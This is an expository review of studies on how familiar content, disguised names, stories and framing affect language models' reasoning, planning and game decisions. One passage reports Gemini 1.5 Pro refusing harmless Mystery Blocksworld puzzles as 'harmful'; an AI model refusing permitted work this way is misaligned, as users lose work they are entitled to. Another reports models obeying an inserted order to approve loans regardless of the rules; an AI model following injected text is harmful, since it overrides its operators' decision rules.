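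The models also did better on Wason's selection task with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, as people do, though the difference was clearly significant for only three of the five models. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that these effects may arise because models copy human mistakes in the training text, or because they learn that believable statements are usually more common in text, which helps them predict it. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

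In 2026 a research competition, SemEval-2026 Task 11, made the content effect part of the score. As *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, the organisers sort syllogisms by whether they are valid and whether they are plausible. They compute the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments and the difference between plausible and implausible ones, and define the content effect (CE) as the average of the two. The final score is

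accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

so a model with no content effect keeps its full accuracy. But this definition also picks up errors that have nothing to do with content. A model that answers "valid" every time is right on all the valid arguments and none of the invalid ones, a difference of 100 points. Its accuracy is the same for plausible and implausible arguments, so its content effect comes out at 50 points, although it ignores the content completely. The accuracies for the four groups are more informative than the single number.

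Writing out the steps does not always help with syllogisms. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a chain of thought often had the same bias as a direct answer. In one case, the written reasoning confused whether a conclusion followed with whether birds are really cows.

### Twelve laboratories and a copying accident

Syllogisms have only two possible answers, so it is hard to tell what caused a wrong one. Zeevi and colleagues built a problem with thousands of possible answers. One is correct, and another is nearly as good and can be made to look more believable.

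They introduce it with the example of three laboratories, A, B and C, that have repeated some of one another's experiments. A copying accident may have reversed all the results in one or more laboratories' records, so that increases appear as decreases and decreases as increases. When two laboratories run the same experiment, the true result is the same in both. So if A and B report the same direction for an experiment they share, either both records are reversed or neither is. If they report opposite directions, exactly one is reversed.

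Let *x*ᴀ be 1 if A's records are reversed and 0 if they are not, and likewise for B and C. The operation XOR ("exclusive or"), written ⊕, gives 0 when two values are equal and 1 when they differ. Suppose that A and B agree on one experiment, B and C agree on another, and A and C disagree on a third:

*x*ᴀ ⊕ *x*ʙ = 0
*x*ʙ ⊕ *x*ᴄ = 0
*x*ᴀ ⊕ *x*ᴄ = 1

The first two constraints make A equal to C, and the last one makes them different, so no assignment of values satisfies all three. The task is to satisfy as many as possible. Of the eight assignments, six satisfy two constraints and two satisfy none.

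Each problem in the experiment has 12 laboratories and 24 constraints. Of these constraints, 22 come from shared experiments, and two come from information given to the model at the start about whether two of the laboratories' records are reversed. Zeevi and colleagues scored all 4,096 possible assignments to make sure that in each problem one assignment satisfies 23 constraints (the correct answer), one satisfies 22 (the runner-up), and no other satisfies more than 21.

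In the prose versions, each shared experiment becomes two short reports, one from each laboratory. The 44 reports have no labels showing which ones describe the same experiment. One laboratory might report that the activity of an immune gene fell after cells received poly(I:C), a synthetic imitation of viral RNA, although the expected result is a rise. If that laboratory's records are reversed, the activity actually rose. Each assignment therefore implies a set of true results, which may fit known biology well or badly.

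In the version where biology favours the runner-up, the runner-up's results match expectations in 15 to 21 more reports than the correct answer's results do. Zeevi and colleagues made a neutral version by reversing both reports of selected experiments, so two laboratories that had reported a fall now report a rise. The laboratories still agree, so the constraint is the same, but the runner-up no longer fits the biology better.

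This comparison avoids most of the problems that affect tests of cover stories. The two records describe the same experiments in the same style and differ only in the directions of some results, so neither the length of the text nor the difficulty of finding the pairs can explain a gap between them. However, the experiment has no version in which biology favours the correct answer, so it does not measure how much background knowledge can help.

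Two further versions keep the record that favours the runner-up and add an instruction to look for a suitable formal representation and use it. One of them also tells the model that the results come from paired experiments, each performed independently by two laboratories, but does not identify the pairs.

The main test used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and Zeevi and colleagues repeated it with four other models. The table shows how often each model found the correct answer to the 48 problems:

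| Model | Constraints stated directly | Biology favours runner-up | Biology neutral | Favours runner-up, asked to formalise | Favours runner-up, asked to formalise and told of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 65% | 77% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 27% | 79% | 44% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73% | 27% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 13% | 31% | 31% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 31% | 79% | 56% | 69% |
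| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 0% | 69% | 8% | 63% |

Making the biology neutral raised Opus 5's accuracy by 52.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33.3 to 68.8). Its wrong answers show that the biology caused the difference. Opus 5 gave the runner-up as its answer to 34 of the 48 problems when the biology favoured that answer, but only once when the biology was neutral.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rise was 12.5 points, with an interval from −4.2 to 29.2 (p = 0.21). This result is compatible with either no effect or a fairly large one, so it does not show that the biology makes no difference to Sol's answers.

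Even with neutral biology, accuracy was 13 points lower for Sol and 17 points lower for Opus 5 than when the constraints were stated directly. This part of the loss comes from having to extract the constraints from prose.

The sentence about paired experiments raised Opus 5's accuracy from 44% to 92%, a gain of 47.9 points (31.2 to 64.6). It made almost no difference for Sol (−2.1 points, −14.6 to 10.4), because the request to formalise had already raised Sol's accuracy to 88%. Zeevi and colleagues do not test the effect of that request on its own. But Sol solved 31 problems without the request and 42 with it, a difference that would be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test however the individual answers were paired. Opus 5 solved 13 without it and 21 with it, which may or may not be significant, depending on the pairing.

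Opus 5's 92% is probably the most revealing figure in the study. To reach it, Opus 5 had to find the 22 pairs among 44 reports and solve the resulting problem, with the misleading biology still there. Its failures on the same record without the extra sentence were therefore not due to poor reading or calculation. It may have judged each laboratory by whether its results looked right, instead of comparing the laboratories with each other, but this is a guess because Zeevi and colleagues recorded only the final answers.

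The runner-up is wrong under the rules of the problem, because it breaks two constraints and the prompts allow for only one inconsistent relation. A biologist might still prefer it, finding it easier to believe that two comparisons went wrong than that eight or more textbook results are false. Zeevi and colleagues accept this point and do not claim that satisfying more constraints is always better science.

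The other models show the same pattern to different degrees. Making the biology neutral raised accuracy by 48 to 69 points for the three Claude models and by 13 to 33 points for the three GPT models. When biology favoured the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 5 never found the correct answer and gave the runner-up in 42 of the 48 cases. GPT-5.6 Terra's 33-point gain would be statistically significant however its answers were paired, so the effect is not limited to Claude. However, Terra and GPT-5.5 solved fewer than 75% of the problems even when the constraints were stated directly, so some of their errors on the prose are probably unrelated to the biology.

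The study is small, with 48 problems and one answer per model for each version. It covers only one kind of problem, and the biology is synthetic. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the expected results, and no independent expert checked them. If Sol's proposals shaped the misleading records, those records should have been at least as likely to mislead Sol as the other models, which makes its resistance more impressive. But the reports may also have been easier for Sol to match up because it had helped to write them.

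### Familiar wording for a different problem

Models also know many famous problems, and this knowledge can mislead them when a new problem only looks like an old one. To test this, researchers keep a famous problem's wording but change the mathematics, so the two versions are not isomorphic and have different correct answers.

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, modified problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In one original problem, the number of people infected with a virus doubles every day and the whole city is infected after six days, so half the city is infected after five, one doubling earlier. In the modified problem, the number grows by the same amount each day, so half the city is infected after about three days.

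On average, five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, solved 86.8% of the original growth problems but 12.5% of the modified ones, even when prompted to think step by step. Another set replaced two prices to be added with two distances that share a stretch of road, so simply adding them gives the wrong answer. Average accuracy fell from 99.1% to 1.5%, and in 96% of the wrong answers the model had added the distances.

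OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved only 10.0% of the modified problems across three sets, and most of its wrong answers were correct for the original problem. When Ma and colleagues changed only the numbers in the original growth problems, its accuracy stayed almost the same. So o1-preview had a general method rather than just memorised answers, and it applied this method to modified problems that needed a different one.

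The human comparison is weak because five researchers from the same laboratory each answered a fifth of the problems. The researchers did somewhat worse on the modified distance problems, which are harder than the originals, and better on the modified growth problems, which are easier. The models did far worse on both, so added difficulty cannot explain their results.

Examples in the prompt reduce this kind of error but do not remove it. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) used elementary-school problems with small changes that alter the solution. Some prompts included the original problem with its solution, and others included up to five other changed problems. Accuracy was still more than 30 points lower on the changed problems than on the originals.

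Newer models make similar mistakes with riddles. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which removes the trick. They made 30 pairs of original and altered riddles and put each question ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hundred people each answered six of the questions.

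| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did significantly worse on the altered riddles, although the drop was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right 91% of the time overall. Fascendini and colleagues also tested for memorisation by giving the models the beginning of each real riddle and having them complete it. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the real version and the less likely to solve the altered one. This is good evidence that remembering a riddle helped models with the real version and misled them on the altered one.

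The models answered without an extended reasoning mode and gave only a one-sentence explanation, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length before answering. The question "How is that possible?" also suggests a trick, but people who saw the same question usually gave the plain answer.

### Planning with disguised names

The remaining way to separate logic from background knowledge is to remove the familiar words. Researchers have done this most often with planning problems, which give a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has effects, and certain conditions must hold before it can be taken.

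In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down there, stack one on another or unstack it. The block it takes and any block it stacks onto must have nothing on top. If block A is on block B and the goal is to have B on A, the shortest plan is to unstack A, put it down, pick up B and stack it on A.

Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but different names. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists one set of names, in which "unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb", "pick up" becomes "attack" and "stack" becomes "overcome". The plan for the two blocks becomes feast, succumb, attack and overcome. The conditions are also renamed: a block with nothing on it has "province", and an empty hand is "harmony". The prompt states all the rules in these words and includes everything needed for the solution.

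Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, with 600 problems of three to five blocks. They validated plans with VAL, a program that carries out a plan step by step and checks that each action is allowed and that the plan reaches the goal.

They also compared misleading names, which were ordinary words with unrelated meanings like those above, with random strings. GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 problems with the normal names, one with the misleading names and none with the random strings. After seeing one example with its solution, it solved 206, 26 and 12. Most of the drop therefore came from losing the familiar words, and there is no sign that the wrong associations of words like "attack" lowered the score further. But with so few correct answers, a difference between the misleading names and the random strings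 would have been hard to detect.

Misleading names can also lead a model to refuse to answer. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports a later test that got no results from Gemini 1.5 Pro on Mystery Blocksworld, because the model refused on the grounds that answering would be harmful.

The best ordinary model in that test, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the problems with normal names, but no ordinary model reached 5% with the misleading names. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised names back into the normal ones, GPT-4 solved only about 10% of the problems, compared with about 35% when they were undisguised. It could translate the names and sometimes plan, but it rarely did both in one answer. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* reports that a model trained specifically on planning solved none of the disguised problems and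 tended to write the original action names instead of those in the prompt.

The reasoning model o1-preview did much better. It solved 97.8% of the problems with normal names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings. The version with random strings also replaced English sentences with a formal planning language, so the names may not be the only reason for the last drop. Fast Downward, a classical planning program, solved every problem in all three versions, in about a quarter of a second each.

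### Losing the meaning or losing the memory

Disguising a problem can lower accuracy because it removes familiar names, which may help a model interpret the rules or retrieve a solution from its training data. The Mystery Zebra puzzles are useful because they replace the original words with other meaningful ones.

*Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed, 2025) uses two famous logic puzzles, "Zebra" and "Einstein", in which clues such as "the dog owner drinks coffee" determine who lives in each of five houses, what they drink and which pet they keep. Beyer and Reed turned the clues into symbols and then wrote them out again with other content. They replaced between one and all five of the categories, for example drinks with hobbies. In a further version they kept the categories and changed only the items, for example yellow to azure. The clues still link the items in the same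 way, and hobbies are no harder to understand than drinks.

Beyer and Reed scored models by the share of items they placed correctly, which averages 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were almost perfect on the original Einstein puzzle, but their scores fell as more of the categories changed, and were close to 20% when all five had changed. Replacing the items with similar ones, such as yellow with azure, lowered scores about as much. DeepSeek-R1 kept a high score on this puzzle until more than two categories had changed. When only some categories had changed, it filled in the unchanged rows perfectly and made its mistakes in the changed ones.

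A model that reasons from the clues would not be expected to make errors only in the new rows, since the clues connect the rows. R1 was probably recalling the published solution and filling in the rest. The open models in the study also did about as well on the changed puzzles as on newly generated puzzles of the same size, so the changes seem to have removed the advantage of having seen the puzzle before without otherwise making it harder. Each kind of change had only three versions per puzzle, which is enough to show a fall from nearly 100% to 20% but not to compare small differences.

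Models can rely less on memory when problems are newly generated. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, generated 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the names with meaningless ones. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and checked every plan by simulating it.

| Share of names replaced | Problems solved | 95% confidence interval |
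|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52.0% to 79.9% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47.0% to 75.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.9% to 62.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24.2% to 53.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26.3% to 55.4% |

Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop of 27.5 points to the loss of meaning. That is plausible, but the numbers are small, since the model solved 27 problems with normal names and 16 with meaningless ones. The difference may or may not be statistically significant, depending on how many problems the model solved in both versions. The additional failures were both badly written actions and actions that broke the rules. Some may therefore be mistakes in copying strange names rather than in planning, though these still matter to a user. The normal names may also have helped the model recognise Blocksworld, a familiar type of problem.

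### Disguised planning on frontier models

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran the largest test of recent models in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The paper's revised version includes Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight planning settings, such as transporting packages, running a lift and pushing boxes around a warehouse. Many are far larger than the earlier problems, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. In the disguised version, random strings replace the names of all actions, conditions and objects. The validation tool VAL checked every plan.

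The table compares the models with Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won a category of the 2023 International Planning Competition. It had 30 minutes for each problem, and its results do not depend on the names.

| Solver | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −30 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −53 |
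| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0 |

When meaningful names were removed from the planning problems, GPT-4.1 solved none of them, and GPT-4 had solved almost none in 2023. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems than it did with the names, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved almost as many as the planner. Some models can therefore solve hard planning problems from the formal rules alone, which no model could do reliably two years earlier.

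Each model had one attempt per problem, so part of each change is due to chance. GPT-5's loss is too large to be due to chance alone, however many of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 45 of its answers had changed in total, and Corrêa and colleagues do not report that number. Some scores also rose when the problems were disguised. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved 34 of the disguised transport problems and 30 of the normal ones.

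In its chains of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognised four of the eight disguised settings from their structure, for instance identifying the box-pushing game Sokoban with every name replaced. It never recognised the other four. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the recognised settings and from 141 to 134 in the others. The equal losses suggest that its success did not depend on recognising the setting.

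A model can be nearly as accurate on disguised problems as on ones with familiar words, but it still takes longer to solve them. Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Earlier models also needed more time or tokens, even on much smaller problems. o1-preview's average time rose from 40 seconds with normal names to 83 seconds with misleading ones. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a small open reasoning model, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery Blocksworld problem, far more than for the same kind of problem with normal names.

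## The same game or decision in different settings

A plan either reaches its goal or fails, and one solver can work it out alone. In a game, the result also depends on what another player chooses. Games are well suited to testing the effects of the setting because the scores can stay the same while the players change from firms to countries to friends.

### What a payoff table decides

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, use the following points, with the first player's score before the second's:

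| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a business story, cooperating could mean keeping prices high and defecting could mean undercutting the other firm. In other stories, two countries could keep to an arms limit or secretly exceed it, and each of two friends sharing a flat could do half the cleaning or leave it to the other. The stories are isomorphic if the same choices earn the same points in each.

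A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. If the second player cooperates, the first gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is the best response either way, so the first player does not need to predict the second's choice, and the same is true in reverse. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, and the only one here is for both to defect. An exact solver can find it by looking for a cell in the payoff table where neither player would gain by switching alone. Both players get 1 point, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated.

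This answer assumes that the players care only about their own points. Suppose each friend values the other's points at a fraction *w* of their own. Against a friend who cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5. Against a friend who defects, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*. If *w* is above 2/3, cooperating is better in both cases. Someone who cooperates with a friend and defects against a rival firm may therefore have understood the table. A researcher can call this a mistake only if the instructions were to maximise one's own points and consider nothing else.

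Some tables leave the choice open even under that instruction. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, used four games that differ in how a player's possible scores are ranked. The numbers below are constructed to fit their definitions:

| Game | Both cooperate | Only I defect | Only I cooperate | Both defect | My best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Always defect |
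| Snowdrift | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Do the opposite of the other player |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Do the same as the other player |
| Prisoner's Delight | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Always cooperate |

Stag Hunt has one equilibrium in which both players cooperate and another in which both defect. With these payoffs, cooperating is better if the other player cooperates with a probability above 1/3. That probability isn't in the table, but the setting may be evidence of it. A player can reasonably expect a friend to cooperate and a competitor to defect, and choose accordingly. Changing the choice with the setting is therefore clearly an error only in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Prisoner's Delight, where the best response doesn't depend on what the other player does.

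### Games among executives, diplomats and friends

People choose differently when the same game is framed as a Wall Street venture or as a community endeavour. Lorè and Heydari tested whether language models do too. They combined the four games with five settings: a summit between heads of state, a meeting between chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 received the payoffs in the prompt and played each of the 20 combinations 300 times.

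GPT-3.5 usually defected, even in the Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating always gives a higher payoff. The setting predicted its choices better than the game did, but neither predicted them well. The game mattered more than the setting for GPT-4. It always cooperated with friends in every game. In the other settings, it mostly cooperated in Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Delight and defected in the other two games. Llama 2 responded to both the game and the setting.

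GPT-4's pattern, which looks like strategic reasoning, could also come from a simpler rule of cooperating only when mutual cooperation gives the highest score in the table. This was the case in both games in which it cooperated. Lorè and Heydari suspect that this score strongly influenced GPT-4, and they found that it often described other games as versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Snowdrift, two players who followed this rule would both defect and get the lowest possible score. When the game was set between friends, GPT-4 argued that the long-term relationship mattered more than the points, although the description of the game ruled this out.

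These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, and their answers were limited to 50 tokens for the GPT models and 8 for Llama 2, which left little or no room to work through a table before choosing.

Robinson and Burden used a much wider range of stories. A Llama model wrote 100 stories for each combination of a topic (such as business, sport or fifth-century politics), a relationship (allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances) and a real or imaginary world. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then chose between two options in each story. Robinson and Burden instructed the models to consider only the situation described and ignore any future effects.

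GPT-4o cooperated in 72% of the stories about allies, 61% of those about neutral acquaintances and 44% of those about enemies. Llama cooperated in 75% of the stories about present-day world politics and 26% of those about sporting events. Some of the largest differences do not show up in the averages. GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time in both real and imaginary worlds, but in stories about allies in fifth-century politics, it cooperated 98% of the time in the real world and 37% in an imaginary one.

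Robinson and Burden treat defecting as the rational choice in every story because all the stories come from the payoff table above. They told the story writer not to state the payoffs, so that models would respond to the situation instead of reciting a known answer. This makes the stories more natural, but a reader can't be sure which game they describe.

The problem appears in one published story, in which the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each decide whether to attach strict or flexible conditions to loans. If both are strict, they achieve "a moderate level of success". If only the Fund is flexible, it gains a short-term advantage in influence. If both are flexible, they face serious difficulties and a strained partnership. For this to be a Prisoner's Dilemma, the Fund must prefer the short-term influence to the moderate success. But a director of the Fund could easily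 prefer the success, which would make the game Stag Hunt or even the Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating can be the best response.

Some of the variation between settings may therefore arise because models reasonably read the stories as different games, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. Models often named the Prisoner's Dilemma in a story, and their choices varied just as much when they did. The decision also changed in 15% of stories for Llama and Claude and in 21% for GPT-4o when Robinson and Burden swapped the letters A and B between the two options, which doesn't alter the game under any reading. Some of these changes are probably random, since the researchers ran each version only once.

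In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play repeated games with two options against an opponent who followed a fixed but hidden strategy, such as choosing A 28% of the time. They also retold the game as a story in which the player is a chief executive who picks one of two business strategies before each meeting with another firm. The text of the retold version kept the same payoffs and record of past rounds.

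The main experiments used the open models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Sobotka and colleagues estimated the opponent's strategy both by asking the model and by training a simple statistical readout on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. The readout was usually more accurate than the model's stated answer. Accuracy fell when the inference needed more steps, and the models adjusted less and less correctly to new evidence as a game went on. These findings also held in the chief executive's version, except that the smaller models became substantially worse at inferring the opponent's strategy, perhaps because the business story contains more irrelevant text.

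This is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence about decisions, because a model can infer the same thing from both versions and still act differently. Sobotka and colleagues repeated their tests of what the models infer, but did not compare the moves the models chose in the two versions. In the abstract version, the open models often failed to act on what they inferred, and would have earned more in about 95% of games by playing the best response to the estimate in their own activations. One reason was a bias towards the letter A. Llama gave the best response a high probability, often above 90%, when it was labelled A, and a much lower one when it was labelled B.

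GPT-5.4 mini did far better. It would have earned more by acting on its own stated estimate in only 8.5% of games, though this rose to 28.1% when the games had three options instead of two.

### Three investigations with the same steps

A story has few ways to change what a model does when the task is a single choice between two options. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) tested a longer task in *The Story Shapes the Agent*. They built three text games in which the model has to investigate something before it can answer. In the first, a student on a tropical research island looks for the cause of a disease outbreak. In the second, a support engineer deals with an urgent computer fault, and in the third, a detective investigates a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion.

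Each game has four stages. The model first identifies the general category of the problem, then the specific disease, fault or suspect, then where it came from or took place, and finally the treatment, repair or method. On each turn, the model chooses one of four kinds of action: reading a document, talking to a character, running a test or moving to another location. It may use each source only once per stage. Between stages, the game clears the model's memory of everything except its last answer.

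Wang and colleagues also gave the model one of ten personas, each described in about 80 words. For example, one "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", and another reads carefully and checks facts. They ran each persona three times on each of seven scenarios per game, with Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. This gives 210 sessions for each of nine pairs of model and game, or 1,890 in total.

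The table shows how the models divided their actions, with the range across the three models. The remaining actions were moves.

| Action | Disease outbreak | Computer fault | Diamond theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 21–27% | 52–63% | 36–46% |
| Talking | 29–39% | 6–8% | 14–21% |
| Testing | 3–6% | 4–7% | 14–19% |

All three models talked most in the disease story, read most in the computer story and tested most in the detective story. Wang and colleagues calculated how much of the variation between sessions the story and the persona each explained. For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much as the persona. For Llama's moves, though, the persona explained 25% of the variation and the story 21%.

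Some personas greatly changed the success rate within a game. But a classifier trained to recognise personas from behaviour in one game identified them in another only 10.4% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. The story still had an effect when Wang and colleagues directly ordered GPT-4o to make at least 60% of its actions one type, as the share of that type differed between games by 17 to 27 percentage points.

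They attribute the differences to associations in the training data, where medical stories involve consultations, computer faults involve documentation and crimes involve forensic tests. To test this, they built a fourth game about a kitchen inspector and predicted that the model would talk more in it than the average for the first three. Talking made up 21.3% of its actions, against an average of 17.7%. The prediction was easy to meet because the computer game's 6% pulls the average down. They also replaced the action words with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA, and the pattern remained or grew stronger. The verbs are therefore unlikely to be the cause, although this test had only seven sessions per game.

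Wang and colleagues conclude that these habits hurt performance more often than not. Their own results are more mixed. The table gives the correlation between success and the action that each story encouraged:

| Story and action | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer fault, reading | +0.35 | +0.32 | +0.34 |
| Disease outbreak, talking | +0.18 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Diamond theft, testing | −0.14 | +0.04 | −0.25 |

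Four of the nine correlations are significantly positive, three are significantly negative and two are indistinguishable from zero. Reading clearly correlated with success in the computer game. The strongest negative correlation, −0.29, accounts for only about 8% of the variation in success. It might also arise because harder scenarios make the model talk more and fail more often.

### Are the three games isomorphic?

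Wang and colleagues call the games structurally isomorphic, meaning that they share their stages, kinds of action and limits. This is looser than a one-to-one match of parts and solutions, which is impossible here because the games have different numbers of parts. The disease game has 7 characters and 12 documents, the computer game has 5 characters and 12 documents, and the detective game has 7 characters and 15 documents.

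The different numbers of documents and characters in the games cannot alone explain the results. If a model picked among documents and characters at random, 37% of these choices would be conversations in the disease game, 29% in the computer game and 32% in the detective game. For GPT-4o the shares were about 54%, 10% and 32%. This matches random picking almost exactly in the detective game, but is far above it in the disease game and far below it in the computer game.

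A more serious concern is that useful information may be placed differently in the two games. Two investigations match only if each clue in one has a counterpart in the other that is equally informative and equally easy to reach. Wang and colleagues describe the sources as functionally equivalent, but the correlations with success give some reason for doubt. For GPT-OSS, moving around more was almost uncorrelated with success in the disease game (−0.06) but had a strong negative correlation with it in the computer game (−0.56). If the games were equivalent, the same kind of action should be about as useful in both, although the correlations could also differ because the model behaved differently.

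Wang and colleagues did not compute the best policy for each scenario, meaning the rule for choosing the next action that solves the case most often or in the fewest turns. They therefore cannot tell how much reading or talking is best in each game. An exact solver could have found this. If the best policy used the same mix of actions in all three games, a model whose mix differed between games would be departing from that policy in at least one of them.

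Letting the story guide the search is not obviously irrational either. A payoff table shows the player all the relevant numbers, but an investigator does not know in advance which source holds the answer. Someone who has fixed many computers has good reason to open the logs first. In an artificial game the answer may be elsewhere, but the player can discover this only by looking. The study is strong evidence that a story changes how these models go about a task, and much weaker evidence that it makes them worse at it. A cleaner test would rename every source and clue in a single investigation, one for one, so that only the story differs.

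### Emotional stories and explicit rules

When the rules fully determine a decision, the story supplies no missing information. Chun and Elkins tested such decisions with nine cases about loans, grade appeals and emergency triage, including the mortgage application described earlier. They gave eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several open models, the cases with emotional and with neutral text and compared their decisions.

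The emotional accounts changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Stronger emotion had no larger effect. The change was −0.1 points for the mildest accounts, +0.6 for moderate ones and −0.6 for the most intense. Mistral-7B was the only model with a significant change, and it became slightly stricter. However, many of its answers were missing, especially in the neutral condition, so the change may not be real.

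Chun and Elkins compare this with studies of people, including jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence. People's decisions in those studies shifted by roughly 100 times as much on a standard measure of effect size. The studies show that we can't take such resistance for granted, but they used different cases, so they don't measure how people would do on these nine.

The prompts labelled the emotional story inadmissible and told the models to ignore it. The effect stayed negligible when Chun and Elkins removed both the label and the instruction, which suggests that the models were not just following instructions. When they put the story among the facts of the case, the favourable rate rose by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Other added text could still change the models' decisions, since seven of the eight followed an inserted order to approve the application regardless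 of the rules. In a further set of five immigration cases, emotional stories had a small but detectable effect of 0.8 points.

This result is compatible with the one from the investigation games. Chun and Elkins did not change the setting, so a mortgage decision was always presented as a mortgage decision, and the model usually only had to check a few facts against a list. In the investigation games, the model decides what to look at and in what order. Stories may have more influence where the model has more discretion, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show this.

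Explicit rules that are hard to apply also don't stop the story from affecting the answer. In the problems about 12 laboratories, familiar biology usually led Claude Opus 5 away from the only answer the rules allowed. This may be because finding that answer required matching up dozens of reports, whereas a loan officer only has to compare a credit score with a minimum.

### Gains and losses

Gain and loss wording leaves the setting unchanged, but two studies from late 2026 found that it affects language models strongly.

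Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, choices worded in terms of either gains or losses. In one example, an outbreak threatens 600 people. The gain version offers a safe programme that saves 200 of them for certain and a risky one with a 1-in-3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2-in-3 chance of saving no one. In the loss version, the safe programme is described as one in which 400 people die for certain. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the choices were worded as losses.

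The expected number of survivors is 200 for the safe programme and 600 × 1/3 = 200 for the risky one. An exact solver that maximises this number would rate the two equally, so answers can be scored only for consistency across wordings. That test requires the wordings to be equivalent, and Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that theirs may not be in this case. The gain version states how many people are saved but never says that the other 400 will die.

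Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. A prompt might state the odds as a gain ("80% chance of success") or as a loss ("20% chance of not succeeding"). The model could recommend the action ("yes"), advise against it ("no") or answer "uncertain". The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording.

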